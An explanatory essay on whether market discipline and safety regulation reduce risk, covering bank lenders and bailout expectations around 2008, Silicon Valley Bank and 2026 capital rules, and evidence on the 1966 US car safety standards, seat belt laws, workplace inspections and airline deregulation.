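Lenders began to penalise the riskier banks more than the others, as the theory had predicted, after the rating agencies Moody's and Standard & Poor's downgraded more than 1,000 securities linked to subprime mortgages in July 2007. By then the banks could not sell their mortgage assets without taking large losses. The fee for insuring Lehman's debt was about 7% on Friday 12 September 2008, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy the following Monday.

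Elyasiani and Keegan analysed more than 8 million trades in the bonds of 26 large banks and found that buyers demanded higher yields from riskier banks, though only weakly before the crisis. Min's conclusion that market discipline failed completely is therefore somewhat too strong. Between 2003 and late 2007, the features of individual banks and bonds accounted for 23% of the explained variation in yields, and conditions in the wider economy for the rest. Investors could apparently rank the banks by risk to some extent, but underestimated the danger to all of them. A regulator waiting for yields to reach an alarming level would therefore have had no reason to act.

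### Whether lenders were counting on a bailout

The most common explanation for these low prices is that lenders expected the government to protect them, so they had little reason to spend money analyzing banks' risks. The government had protected lenders to Continental Illinois, and in 1998 the Federal Reserve arranged for a group of banks to rescue the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, though without using public money.

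*Bank Rescues and Bailout Expectations* (Hett and Schmidt, 2013) measures changes in investors' expectations of bailouts, using the fact that bailouts protect lenders but not shareholders. In March 2008, for example, the Federal Reserve put up $30 billion to help JPMorgan Chase take over Bear Stearns, a failing investment bank. Bear's bondholders kept their claims in full, while its shareholders got $10 a share for stock that had been worth more than $170 in January 2007.

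Hett and Schmidt's measure is the hedge ratio, which compares how much lenders and shareholders lose when a bank's assets fall in value:

hedge ratio = (change in the value of debt) / (change in the value of shares)

Suppose the assets of a healthy bank fall by $100 million. Its shareholders might bear $98 million of the loss and its lenders $2 million, so the ratio of lenders' loss to shareholders' loss is 0.02. At a weak bank the split might be $75 million and $25 million, a ratio of 0.33. A 50% chance of a bailout halves both ratios, to 0.01 and 0.17. If lenders are certain of a bailout, both ratios are zero, and investors can no longer use debt prices to tell the weak bank from the healthy one.

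Before the crisis, the ratio varied with each bank's risk. This link weakened for investment banks and other large institutions after the Bear Stearns rescue, and almost vanished across the financial sector after Lehman failed. Companies outside finance showed no such change. Officials had let Lehman fail partly to restore market discipline, but the government rescued the insurer AIG a day later, and within weeks Congress approved $700 billion to support the financial system. Hett and Schmidt infer that the chaos after Lehman's failure convinced investors that no government would let such a bank fail again.

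Elyasiani and Keegan reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The share of explained variation in yields due to particular banks and bonds rose to 47% during the crisis and 73% afterwards, which they take as a sign of stronger discipline. Both results can be right, since investors may have paid far more attention to each bank's troubles than before while still charging less than they would have without the prospect of a bailout. Elyasiani and Keegan's percentages also include features of the bonds themselves, which have nothing to do with the bank's risk-taking.

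Hett and Schmidt's test measures changes in bailout expectations, so it cannot show how strong those expectations were to begin with. But they are unlikely to have been the main reason for the calm of 2004–2007. A constant chance of a bailout reduces the extra interest lenders charge, but that extra interest should still rise in proportion to the risk. In the earlier example, it quadruples whether the chance of a bailout is zero or 90%. Unless lenders were becoming steadily more confident of a bailout, flat or falling fees mean they did not think the risk was growing.

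Subprime mortgage securities provide a better test because the government did not guarantee them, and rescuing a bank would not have repaid the people who held them. Yet the AAA-rated securities in an index of deals from early 2006 traded close to their full value in June 2007 and were trading at 69% of it a year later. Lower-rated slices of similar deals had started to lose value earlier in 2007, so some investors had noticed the bad loans but thought the losses would not reach the AAA-rated securities.

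### Hidden risk and the rating agencies

Investors may instead have lacked the information to judge banks. Between July and mid-October 2007, Citigroup told investors that its investment bank had at most $13 billion of exposure to subprime mortgages. The true figure was over $50 billion, and in 2010 the company paid $75 million to settle a case brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Lehman used an accounting device to keep as much as $50 billion of assets off the balance sheet it reported at the end of a quarter.

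Most investors left the analysis of mortgage securities to the rating agencies, which had details of the underlying loans and borrowers. The company selling a security paid for its rating and could go to another agency if it expected a lower one, which gave the agencies a reason to be generous. Regulators increased demand for high ratings by allowing banks to hold less capital against highly rated securities. When thousands of investors rely on the same few ratings, they discover a mistake at the same time, which helps explain why the market turned so suddenly in July 2007.

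Min doubts that missing information was the main problem, since falling house prices and rising defaults were public. The economists Robert Shiller and Dean Baker had warned of a housing bubble, and from early 2006 the hedge fund manager John Paulson bet heavily against mortgage securities. Min also argues that poor information should have muted the market's reactions throughout, but investors went from complacency to panic within weeks. This argument is weaker, because investors who know they cannot tell good banks from bad may well flee all of them once they learn that some are bad.

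The bond insurers' troubles are harder to explain by conflicts of interest or secrecy. These companies promised to cover losses on securities, so their own money was at stake, and they could see the details of what they insured. By September 2007 they had guaranteed more than $1 trillion of securities backed by mortgages and other loans, along with about $300 billion of more complicated products built from such securities. Several failed or came close. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and the Swiss bank UBS also kept tens of billions of dollars of top-rated mortgage securities, which they would hardly have done if they had known what the securities were worth.

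### Managers who made the same mistake

If bank chiefs had foreseen the crisis, they would have had reason to sell their shares, since a bailout would not protect shareholders. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2009), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, found that bank chiefs did not reduce their holdings before or during the crisis, and lost very large sums as a result. James Cayne, who ran Bear Stearns until January 2008, sold his stake that March for about $61 million. It had been worth roughly $1 billion a year earlier.

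Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong ran a similar test on people who worked more closely with mortgages. They compared the home purchases of 400 managers who worked with mortgage securities to those of lawyers and of financial analysts in other fields. The mortgage specialists were no better at avoiding the housing crash, and some bought more property as prices rose. This is good evidence that they believed in what they were selling.

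Bhagat and Bolton (2011) set out the opposing view, that pay schemes led executives to take excessive risks at the expense of long-term shareholders. An executive can lose a fortune and still have made money overall. Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann calculated that the top five executives at Bear Stearns together received about $1.4 billion from bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, and those at Lehman about $1 billion. Their pay may therefore have encouraged them to gamble, even though they expected to win. But Fahlenbrach and Stulz found that banks whose chief executives received more of their pay in options and cash bonuses did no worse in the crisis.

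They also found that banks did worse when their chief executives' interests were more closely aligned with those of shareholders. Min's explanation is that shareholders often want a bank to take more risk. Suppose a bank has $3 billion of shareholders' money and $97 billion of debt, and can take a gamble that is equally likely to gain $5 billion or lose $7 billion. On average the gamble loses $1 billion. But shareholders can lose only their $3 billion, so on average they gain $1 billion and the lenders lose $2 billion. Lenders should charge more in response, but if they do not see the gamble, the only investors pressing the managers are those who benefit from it.

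Min thinks many lenders do not examine a bank's risk because they treat their claims on the bank as money. A company that leaves cash with an investment bank overnight wants to be sure of having it the next day without having to study the bank's accounts. Such lenders ignore small changes in risk and withdraw everything at the first serious doubt. This fits the sudden panic of 2007 but does not explain why banks could issue subordinated debt so cheaply, because people who buy ten-year bonds are investing and have good reason to study the risk.

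The evidence from before July 2007 best fits the explanation that lenders, managers and insurers all misjudged the risk, a mistake that secrecy and generous ratings helped to spread. Expectations of a bailout explain more from March 2008. The difference matters for policy because a credible promise never to rescue banks would give lenders a reason to look for risk but could not guarantee that they recognised it.

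Regulators also underestimated the risk. From 2004 the SEC supervised the five largest American investment banks under a voluntary scheme that required much less capital than ordinary banking rules. By the end of September 2008 Lehman had failed, one rival had bought Bear Stearns, another had agreed to buy Merrill Lynch, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had placed themselves under the Federal Reserve's supervision. Britain's Financial Services Authority, which had supervised Northern Rock and Royal Bank of Scotland before the government had to rescue them, concluded that regulation rather than market prices has to be the main restraint on banks. Regulators can, however, require banks to hold more capital without knowing which loans will go bad, whereas a bank's lenders have no reason to charge for risks they don't see.

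### Banking before deposit insurance

American banks before 1934 show more clearly what lenders do when nobody has promised to protect them. Charles Calomiris and Berry Wilson studied New York City banks between the world wars. In the 1920s the banks made riskier loans but also raised more capital, so their depositors were no less safe. When losses mounted in the 1930s, depositors withdrew money, and the banks responded by cutting dividends and moving into safer assets. This is evidence that depositors influenced the banks as well as monitoring them, while the later studies of bond yields rarely found evidence of influence.

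A natural experiment supports the view that guarantees weaken market discipline. Between 1907 and 1917 eight states, including Oklahoma, Kansas and Texas, set up deposit insurance for state-chartered banks. Nationally chartered banks in the same towns could not join. Calomiris and Matthew Jaremski found that the insured banks took more risk when farm prices boomed during the First World War, and drew deposits away from uninsured banks nearby. Prices collapsed after 1920, and by the early 1930s all eight schemes had closed. This comparison is much stronger evidence than anything from 2008 because the two kinds of bank served the same local economies.

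Discipline by depositors also did great damage. About 9,000 American banks stopped paying depositors between 1930 and 1933. Calomiris and Joseph Mason found that most of the banks that failed in a Chicago panic of June 1932 had been weak beforehand, so the withdrawals were not random. But people had withdrawn money from strong banks too, and banks that expect withdrawals hoard cash and stop lending. Much of the harm fell on businesses and workers who had never dealt with the failed banks, and depositors had no reason to consider it. Congress introduced federal deposit insurance to stop these runs, and accepted weaker discipline in exchange.

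### Silicon Valley Bank

After 2008 the American government tried to convince lenders that they would bear future losses. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required large banks to plan for their orderly failure. Research by Bhanu Balasubramnian and Ken Cyree, cited by Elyasiani and Keegan, found that the act removed 94% of the discount that the biggest banks had received on their subordinated debt. Since 2019 the eight American banks that regulators rate as most important to the global financial system have also had to keep enough long-term debt outstanding to absorb heavy losses, a requirement that resembles the proposals of the 1990s.

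Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies in California, was not among the eight, but its depositors had more reason than most to watch it closely. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured. The bank had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. At the end of that year, its accounts showed a loss of about $15 billion on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, compared with $16 billion of shareholders' money. Accounting rules let it leave this loss out of its profits and capital.

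A few analysts and short sellers noticed, but most depositors did nothing, and the bank's shares were higher at the end of February 2023 than at the start of the year. On 8 March the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling other bonds and needed to raise new capital. The next day depositors withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, and they asked for another $100 billion the morning after. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

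Depositors were right that Silicon Valley Bank was weak, but they reacted months after the loss appeared in its accounts, which left managers no time to reduce the bank's risk. Higher funding costs in the summer of 2022 might have forced it to raise capital while it still could. The run spread, and Signature Bank closed two days later. First Republic failed on 1 May 2023. The government did not protect shareholders at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature, but it protected every depositor, including the uninsured, which gave large depositors less reason to watch their banks in future.

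Supervisors had noticed more than investors had. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved warnings from the Federal Reserve, which later admitted that its staff had not acted forcefully enough. According to the Chinese newspaper Securities Times (证券时报, 2026), an outside review has since found that divided authority between the Federal Reserve's board and its regional banks weakened supervision. Regulators, too, can monitor a bank without influencing what it does.

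### Capital rules in 2026

American regulators now rely mainly on capital requirements and on yearly stress tests, which estimate how much each large bank would lose in a severe recession. In 2023 they proposed raising capital requirements by 19% (Roland, *US Fed proposes 4.8% net decrease in capital requirements for largest banks*, 2026), and banks lobbied hard against the increase. In 2024 the Federal Reserve cut the proposed increase to 9% for the largest banks (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026).

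In March 2026 regulators instead proposed reducing capital requirements. The Federal Reserve estimates that the proposals would cut core capital requirements by 4.8% for the largest banks, 5.2% for the next group and 7.8% for smaller ones (National Mortgage News, *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*). The 4.8% figure includes planned changes to the stress tests, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The Federal Reserve (2026) expects capital to remain substantially higher than before the financial crisis.

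One part of the package is stricter and addresses the weakness that Silicon Valley Bank exposed. The OCC (2026), which regulates nationally chartered banks, explains that certain large banks would have to count unrealised gains and losses on some of their securities when calculating their capital. The requirement would not cover every bond that a bank intends to hold to maturity, and those bonds accounted for most of Silicon Valley Bank's losses.

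On 30 September 2026, the Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 to average each bank's stress test results over two years and to invite public comment on its models and scenarios every year (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Averaging makes capital requirements steadier but delays the full effect of a bad result. The board is due to vote on the final capital rules on 10 December (Gayed 2026, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*).

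## Whether safety rules changed accident trends

The effects of a car safety law are easier to measure than those of bank capital rules, because road deaths are more common than large bank failures and American officials have figures on road deaths for every year since 1900. Researchers have still argued for fifty years over what the law achieved, mainly because they disagree about what would have happened without it.

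### The law of 1966

According to Albaum, the police, driving teachers and safety associations assumed for decades that drivers caused almost all crashes and that manufacturers already made cars as safe as they could. A conference appointed by President Roosevelt disagreed in 1936 and urged carmakers to build safer bodies without waiting for the government to require it. Carmakers mostly ignored the advice. One exception was the 1937 Dodge. Claire Straith, a Detroit plastic surgeon who had treated people whose faces had hit the inside of a car, caught Walter Chrysler's attention, and the Dodge was then given less dangerous knobs and handles.

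The politics changed when deaths began to climb. The Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (2026) reports 36,285 deaths in 1961 and 50,894 in 1966. Abraham Ribicoff, a senator who had run the Connecticut speeding crackdown as governor, opened hearings in 1965. Ralph Nader's book on dangerous car designs came out that November. GM hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and in March 1966 its president apologised in front of Ribicoff's subcommittee. That summer both houses of Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act without a dissenting vote.

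Under the act, a new federal agency had to set standards for all new cars. The first standards took effect at the start of 1968 and required seat belts, padded instrument panels, brakes with a back-up circuit, windscreens that an occupant's head would not go through, and steering columns that collapse instead of impaling the driver.

### A decline that began long before the law

Road deaths per mile had been falling for decades before Congress acted, and the argument that these rules added little starts from that decline. The rates below come from the Federal Highway Administration.

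| Period | Deaths per 100 million miles, start and end | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1925–1961 | 16.98 to 4.92 | −3.4% |
| 1961–1966 | 4.92 to 5.50 | +2.3% |
| 1966–1973 | 5.50 to 4.20 | −3.8% |
| 1973–1975 | 4.20 to 3.43 | −9.6% |
| 1975–1985 | 3.43 to 2.47 | −3.2% |
| 1985–2010 | 2.47 to 1.11 | −3.1% |
| 2010–2024 | 1.11 to 1.19 | +0.5% |

Semmens and Kresich (1987), in *What if Everything We Know About Highway Safety is Wrong?*, plotted this rate on a logarithmic scale, where a constant percentage fall appears as a straight line. From 1925 to 1985 the points stay close to a line that falls by 3% a year. They argue that the line should bend if safety laws had made a large difference. They also point out that death rates fall in most countries as car ownership spreads, a pattern called Smeed's law. Poor countries with few vehicles had about the same death rates in modern, safety-equipped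 cars as Americans once had in the Model T Ford. So much of the decline must have come from things other than the car, such as better roads, better hospitals and people getting used to traffic.

This is a serious argument, but the lack of a visible bend in the trend is weaker evidence than it looks, because standards apply only to new cars, which replace roughly a tenth of those on the road each year. If the 1968 rules eventually prevented a sixth of all deaths and took ten years to reach every car, the death rate would fall by a little under 5% a year for that decade instead of 3%, and then go back to falling by 3%. Few people would notice that on a graph covering sixty years. The death rate did fall faster than usual between 1966 and 1975, though the oil crisis and the national 55 mph speed limit explain part of the drop after 1973.

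Semmens and Kresich also observe that about 19 in every 100,000 Americans died on the roads in both 1925 and 1985. But Americans drove more than fourteen times as many miles in 1985, while the population had only about doubled.

### Peltzman's projection

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known attempt to measure the law's effect, in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). Engineering studies at the time implied that annual deaths would be 20% higher without the required devices. Peltzman tested this by working out, from the years before the law, what the death rate would have been afterwards. He used annual figures for 1947 to 1965 and an equation that was roughly

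log(death rate) = *a* + *b*₁(time) + *b*₂(income) + *b*₃(cost of an accident) + *b*₄(alcohol) + *b*₅(speed) + *b*₆(share of young people)

The time term stands for steady improvement from causes he could not measure. The other terms allow the death rate to depart from that trend. The share of young people mattered a great deal because the first baby boomers reached driving age in the early 1960s, which could help explain why the death rate was rising before 1966. Accounting for such factors makes his method much better than comparing the years before and after the law.

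Peltzman then put the actual values for 1966 to 1972 into the equation and compared its predictions with the real death rates. The overall rates were about the same, but fewer people inside cars and more pedestrians and motorcyclists had died than the equation predicted. His most confident conclusion, which the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes with approval, was that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate".

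Peltzman gave two reasons why the engineers might have been wrong. Carmakers would have fitted some of the devices without a law because buyers wanted some safety, and drivers might respond to a safer car by driving less carefully. In a more cautious version for a Washington think tank, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975), he called the evidence broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking.

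### How drivers could cancel out a safety device

Peltzman assumed that people want to drive fast or carelessly and accept some risk to do so. He reasoned that a safer car lowers that risk, so people drive faster or less carefully. Some economists call this offsetting behaviour the Peltzman effect.

LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, a textbook chapter, shows how the offset could be complete. Let *x* be the risk of an accident that a driver accepts, between 0 and 1, and let *S* be the safety of the car. The driver can drive with an intensity of *S* × *x*, and chooses *x* to make the following as large as possible:

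satisfaction = (1 − *x*) × *S* × *x*

The best choice is *x* = 0.5 (the chapter uses unrealistically high risks to keep the arithmetic simple). If *S* doubles, satisfaction doubles at every level of risk, so the best choice is still 0.5. The driver drives twice as intensively and is in as much danger as before. But this result depends on the particular formula. With other preferences, drivers would take part of the benefit as safety, and the chapter says the size of that part can only be determined from data.

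Suppose 120 people would die without the devices, 96 of them in cars and 24 outside. If nobody drives differently, the devices save 20 of the people in cars, which matches the engineers' figure. For the total to return to 120, riskier driving would have to increase crashes of every kind by a fifth. About 91 people would then die in cars and 29 outside. Peltzman found this pattern of fewer deaths among car occupants and more among pedestrians.

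Most drivers probably never noticed their main new protection, a different steering column, so a fifth more crashes is a lot to expect from it. Offsetting is more plausible when drivers can feel the difference. The Fraser Institute cites studies in which drivers with antilock brakes followed other cars more closely. It also cites research on NASCAR races, where a compulsory head-and-neck restraint almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers but increased the number of accidents per race. But racing drivers have far more to gain from taking risks than commuters do, so the NASCAR research is weak evidence about ordinary roads.

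### How much depends on the assumed trend

Any estimate like Peltzman's depends heavily on the counterfactual trend. If the death rate starts at *r* and would have fallen by a fraction *g* each year, then after *n* years

expected deaths = miles driven × *r* × (1 − *g*)^*n*

A small change in *g* matters because it compounds. Assuming that deaths fall by 2% a year instead of 3% makes expected deaths about 11% higher after ten years. This difference is at least as large as many estimates of a safety rule's effect.

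The choice of starting year can matter even more. The table compares the 45,500 deaths on American roads in 1975 with three simple projections from the federal figures.

| Assumption | Expected deaths in 1975 | Actual deaths compared with expected |
|---|---|---|
| The 1966 death rate stays the same | 73,000 | 38% fewer |
| The average fall of 1925–1966 continues from 1966 | 57,000 | 20% fewer |
| The average fall of 1925–1961 continues from 1961 | 40,300 | 13% more |

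If the second projection is right, the law and everything else new after 1966 saved more than 11,000 lives in 1975, but if the third is right, the roads had become more dangerous than projected. The only difference between the two is whether the rise of 1961–1966 counts as the start of a worse trend or a temporary departure from the old one, and nobody could have known in 1966 which it was.

Peltzman meant his equation to settle this by explaining the rise. But he estimated seven numbers from only 19 years of data, and several of his variables, such as income and time, rose together. In that situation, many different equations fit the past about equally well but give different predictions. H. C. Joksch showed this in *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (Joksch and Peltzman, 1976). He reconstructed the equations and found them unstable, which in his view made them useless for prediction. He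 also found that Peltzman's comparisons between states were inconsistent with his results over time, and that his conclusions about young drivers did not match their actual accidents.

Graham and Garber (1984), in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, reached a similar conclusion. They found that reasonable changes to Peltzman's model greatly altered its result, and their own analysis of death rates implied that the standards had saved tens of thousands of lives during the 1970s. Their criticism is more secure than their estimate, which also depends on a trend model that could be wrong.

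### Comparing cars instead of years

Comparing cars that met the standards with cars that did not, in the same years, relies less on the national trend. Robertson (1977) argued in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* that Peltzman had ignored such comparisons, and that they showed the standards reducing deaths without making drivers more reckless. In a fuller study of fatal crashes from 1975 to 1978, published in 1981, Robertson compared deaths per mile in vehicles built under different rules, adjusting for vehicle type and age. He concluded that the federal standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths in those four years.

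Robertson found about 16% fewer deaths than he would have expected without the rules, almost exactly the reduction the engineers had predicted. He also found that the regulated cars killed somewhat fewer pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whereas Peltzman's theory predicts that they would kill more.

The cars' age complicates this study design. Every pre-1968 car was at least eight years old by the time of Robertson's data, and old cars are more dangerous for reasons unrelated to how they were designed, including who drives them. *Declining Death Rates Due to Safer Vehicles, Not Better Drivers* (2006) reports that deaths per registered vehicle rose by 1% to 5% with each year of age, even when the vehicle's design had not changed. Robertson adjusted for age, but few of his regulated cars were as old as the unregulated ones, so the adjustment was partly guesswork.

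In *Automobile Safety Regulation and Offsetting Behavior* (1984), Robert Crandall and John Graham kept Peltzman's national death rates but added years and measured the share of each year's driving done in cars that met the standards, so the estimated effect could grow as old cars left the road. They found some sign of offsetting behaviour, but the safety devices saved far more lives than were lost to it. In *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, Garbacz (1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with better data and found that the rules had reduced deaths, with little or no offsetting.

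A later study, *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment* (Keeler 1993), was more favorable to Peltzman than others were. It used data from 2,627 American counties in 1970 and 1980, far more observations than earlier studies had, and controlled for education, alcohol, speed limits and distance from a hospital. None of its estimates of the effect of safety-device regulation was statistically significant, which Keeler took as some support for offsetting. But the standards were national, so counties' exposure to them differed mainly by how new their cars were. With so little variation, the estimates may simply have been too imprecise to detect an effect.

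In an interview with Chris Strong, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman later called his study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He still defends the theory, and says his critics dispute the size of the response and not its existence. His colleague Randall Kroszner writes in Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences* that seat belts did save lives, though more reckless driving offset part of the benefit. That is probably the best reading of the evidence on the 1968 standards as a whole. The claim that the standards saved no lives on net has not held up, but the early studies are too rough to show whether this offsetting took away a twentieth of the benefit or a third.

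### Counting lives device by device

The largest estimates come from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. In 2015 its statistician Charles Kahane calculated that vehicle safety technologies had saved about 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012. Seat belts accounted for about 330,000 of these, energy-absorbing steering columns for 80,000, frontal air bags for 43,000, and stronger door locks and hinges for 42,000.

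Kahane first estimated how much each device reduces the chance of death in a crash, then used the number of people who died to calculate how many were saved. For example, if belts prevent 45% of deaths and 1,000 people died wearing them, about 1,800 would have died without them, so belts saved about 800. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Highway Traffic Safety Policies* (2016) cites a federal estimate that vehicle technology accounts for half the decline in death rates since 1960.

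These estimates measure the effect of the technology, whoever was responsible for it, so they include devices that carmakers fitted before any standard required them. The first federal standards covered several features that were already spreading. Carmakers had made front lap belts standard in 1964, after a number of states passed laws requiring them. GM put collapsible steering columns in its 1967 models, a year before the deadline, but by then the government was demanding them in the cars it bought. It is hard to say how much of this the market drove, because even the early adopters were under some official pressure.

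The 2006 research on vehicle age has the same limit. It found that death rates would have stopped falling in the early 1990s, and then risen, if car designs had not kept improving. But by the 1990s carmakers were responding to crash-test ratings as well as to rules, and the research does not separate their effects.

### Laws that make people wear belts

More than half of Kahane's total also depends on people wearing their belts, which the 1966 act did not require. Requiring carmakers to install belts achieved little until states began requiring people to wear them. Maheshri and Winston report that belt use was still only 19% in 1985, when New York's law, the first to require adults to buckle up, was new. By 1995, 49 states had some kind of belt law and 68% of people wore belts.

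Belt laws are also much easier to study than equipment standards, because states adopted them at different times. Researchers can compare a state that has just passed a law with states that have not, since the national trend affects both. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav did this for 1983 to 1997 in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003). They found that the laws saved lives, though fewer than NHTSA had forecast, and did not significantly increase deaths among pedestrians and others outside the car. In 2023, Mark Anderson, Yang Liang and Joseph Sabia added 22 years of data, used a newer statistical method, and estimated that the laws reduced deaths among vehicle occupants by 5% to 9%.

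Semmens and Kresich give an example less favourable to safety rules. Britain made wearing front-seat belts compulsory in 1983, and deaths fell by 18% among drivers and 25% among front-seat passengers. But they rose by 27% among back-seat passengers, who did not have to wear belts, by 8% among pedestrians and by 13% among cyclists. Offsetting behaviour would produce this pattern. The American studies are stronger evidence, however, because the whole of Britain changed its law on one day, leaving no British comparison group, and because the numbers of cyclists and back-seat passengers killed were small enough to vary a good deal by chance.

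### What crash records leave out

Maheshri and Winston extend their objection to the air-bag studies, that accident reports leave out everyone who avoided a crash, to most research on car safety. A person's risk of dying on the road has two parts:

chance of death = (chance of a crash) × (chance of dying in the crash)

Crash tests and police reports can show how well a seat belt protects people in a crash, but not whether wearing one changes how often they crash. Suppose a belt cuts the chance of dying in a crash by 45%, but people who wear one have 10% more crashes. Their overall risk of dying then falls by about 40%. The error can also go the other way, because careful people are more likely to wear belts. A popular method that compares a belted and an unbelted person in the same car also can't measure changes in how often people crash.

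They infer that crash-based studies exaggerate the benefit of belts, because those studies find that belts reduce deaths by 40% to 60%, while studies of whole states find about 10%. But the state studies largely measure the effect of a law persuading some extra people to buckle up, so they should find a smaller reduction even if the crash-based estimates are right. If belts prevent 45% of deaths and a law raises use from 30% to 50%, deaths in cars should fall by about 10%. Anderson and colleagues found a somewhat smaller reduction of 5% to 9%, which would make sense if the most reckless drivers are the last to comply.

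Maheshri and Winston also note that belt use rose from about 70% in 2000 to 92% in 2023, while deaths fell by only about 2%. But Americans drove 18% more miles in 2023 than in 2000, so deaths per mile fell by about 18%. That is slightly more than the roughly 14% expected from belts alone, based on the crash-based figure. Too much else changed in those years, including electronic stability control and mobile phones, to tell from either number how much belt use affected deaths.

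Kahane's totals do not account for changes in the number of crashes. As Maheshri and Winston point out, such totals also leave out costs, including the inconvenience of wearing a belt and the higher price of a car for people who did not want the device.

### Workplaces and medicine bottles

American workplaces have a similar history. The rate of fatal accidents at work roughly halved between the 1930s and 1970, when Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Kip Viscusi studied the agency's first years, 1972 to 1975, by comparing industries that it inspected heavily with others, and found no significant effect on injuries. When he repeated the comparison for 1973 to 1983, he found a reduction of a few per cent at most.

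The weak results may be due more to poor enforcement than to the rules themselves. OSHA had far too few inspectors to visit most workplaces, and its early fines were small. Employers had stronger financial reasons to prevent accidents than OSHA's inspections and fines. They have to pay more to attract people to dangerous jobs, and in large firms the cost of insurance for injured workers rises with the number of injuries. Michael Moore and Viscusi estimated in 1989 that deaths at work would be at least a fifth higher without that insurance. Because the law requires the insurance, the lives saved are a success for a rule that makes firms pay for harm, and not for the market alone.

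Viscusi also found a case of possible offsetting in the home. From 1972, aspirin had to come in bottles that small children could not easily open. In *The Lulling Effect* (1984), he reported that aspirin poisonings fell no faster than the earlier trend implied, and that poisonings from similar painkillers without the caps increased. He suggested that parents had become careless about where they kept medicines, or left the awkward caps off, and estimated that this caused about 3,500 extra poisonings a year. As with cars, the result depends on the assumed earlier trend. Gregory Rodgers, of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, studied the same kind of packaging on prescription medicines and concluded in 1996 that it had cut child deaths by up to 45%. His employer enforced the rule, which is a reason for caution, but deaths are a better measure than poisonings, many of which are minor.

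The most reliable evidence on workplaces comes from California, where the state's safety agency chose some firms in dangerous industries at random for inspection. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but did not. Injuries fell 9.4% more at the inspected firms, and the cost of injuries fell 26% more. Inspected firms were no more likely to close, and there was no sign that they lost jobs or sales.

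A national trend study could easily have missed an effect of 9.4%, which is smaller than the gap between assuming a 2% and a 3% annual decline for ten years. Viscusi's early results are therefore less informative than they once seemed. However, the lottery measured only the effect of enforcing existing rules, which applied to every firm in the comparison.

### What would make a trend study convincing

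The lottery allowed a fair comparison because chance alone decided which firms the inspectors visited. Where a lottery is impossible, the next best method is to compare groups that adopted a change at different times, as with the belt laws. Maheshri, Winston and Wu (2026) applied this method to cars. Manufacturers fitted driver-assistance features to some versions of a model earlier than to otherwise identical versions, and comparing them suggests that the features reduce fatal single-vehicle accidents by about a third. Winston has long been sceptical of safety mandates, so he had no obvious reason to want a large effect.

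Researchers who have only a national trend can still test their predictions. Peltzman could have fitted his model to the data up to 1960 and used it to predict deaths from 1961 to 1965. If it had missed the rise in deaths in those years, there would have been little reason to trust its prediction for 1970. The result should also hold when the starting year changes, and the study should report any versions of the model that gave a different result.

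One way to test whether a safety device worked is to compare deaths among the people it should protect with deaths among those it should not affect. A collapsible steering column should save drivers in frontal crashes but do nothing for passengers in the back. If back-seat deaths fall just as much, something else is probably responsible. The benefit should also grow as more cars on the road have the device. Casualty counts should include pedestrians, since they would be hurt if drivers offset the added protection by driving less carefully.

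These studies do not show what carmakers would have done without a rule. To estimate that, a researcher needs a place where the rule did not apply, or good evidence of how quickly the device was spreading beforehand. The 1968 standards covered every new car in the country from the same day, and carmakers were already introducing many of the devices, partly under pressure from the states. The studies are therefore fairly good evidence that the devices saved lives, but much weaker evidence for how to divide the credit between Congress and the market.

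## Safety after airlines and nuclear plants were opened to competition

The 1968 car standards left no unregulated cars for comparison. Airlines and nuclear power allow a different test, because government removed economic rules but kept safety rules. The change began in 1978 for airlines. For nuclear power it began in the late 1990s, when many states let plants sell electricity at market prices instead of prices officials had approved.

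The airline and nuclear cases are natural experiments on competition with safety regulation still in place. McKenzie (1991) points out in *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate* that only the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled fares and routes, closed, while the FAA continued to regulate safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) likewise kept its inspectors at every plant and its power to shut down a reactor.

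### Why competition might have made flying less safe

Under the Civil Aeronautics Board, airlines could not freely undercut one another's fares, so they competed on service. After deregulation in 1978, passengers complained that service got worse. Rose explains that economists worried airlines would cut back on safety too, since passengers would be slower to notice. An airline that had exceeded FAA requirements could now save money by doing only the minimum.

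Moses and Savage add that safety can decline even if no airline becomes more careless. More airlines and flights need more inspectors, air traffic controllers and runways, and the government may not provide them.

### Accident rates after 1978

Rose fitted a trend to the accident rate of large American airlines from 1955 to 1977 and extended it to later years. Actual rates after 1978 stayed close to the trend, though they were slightly above it in 1987–1990. Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins, whose work she reviews, calculated that a passenger's risk of being killed on a domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86.

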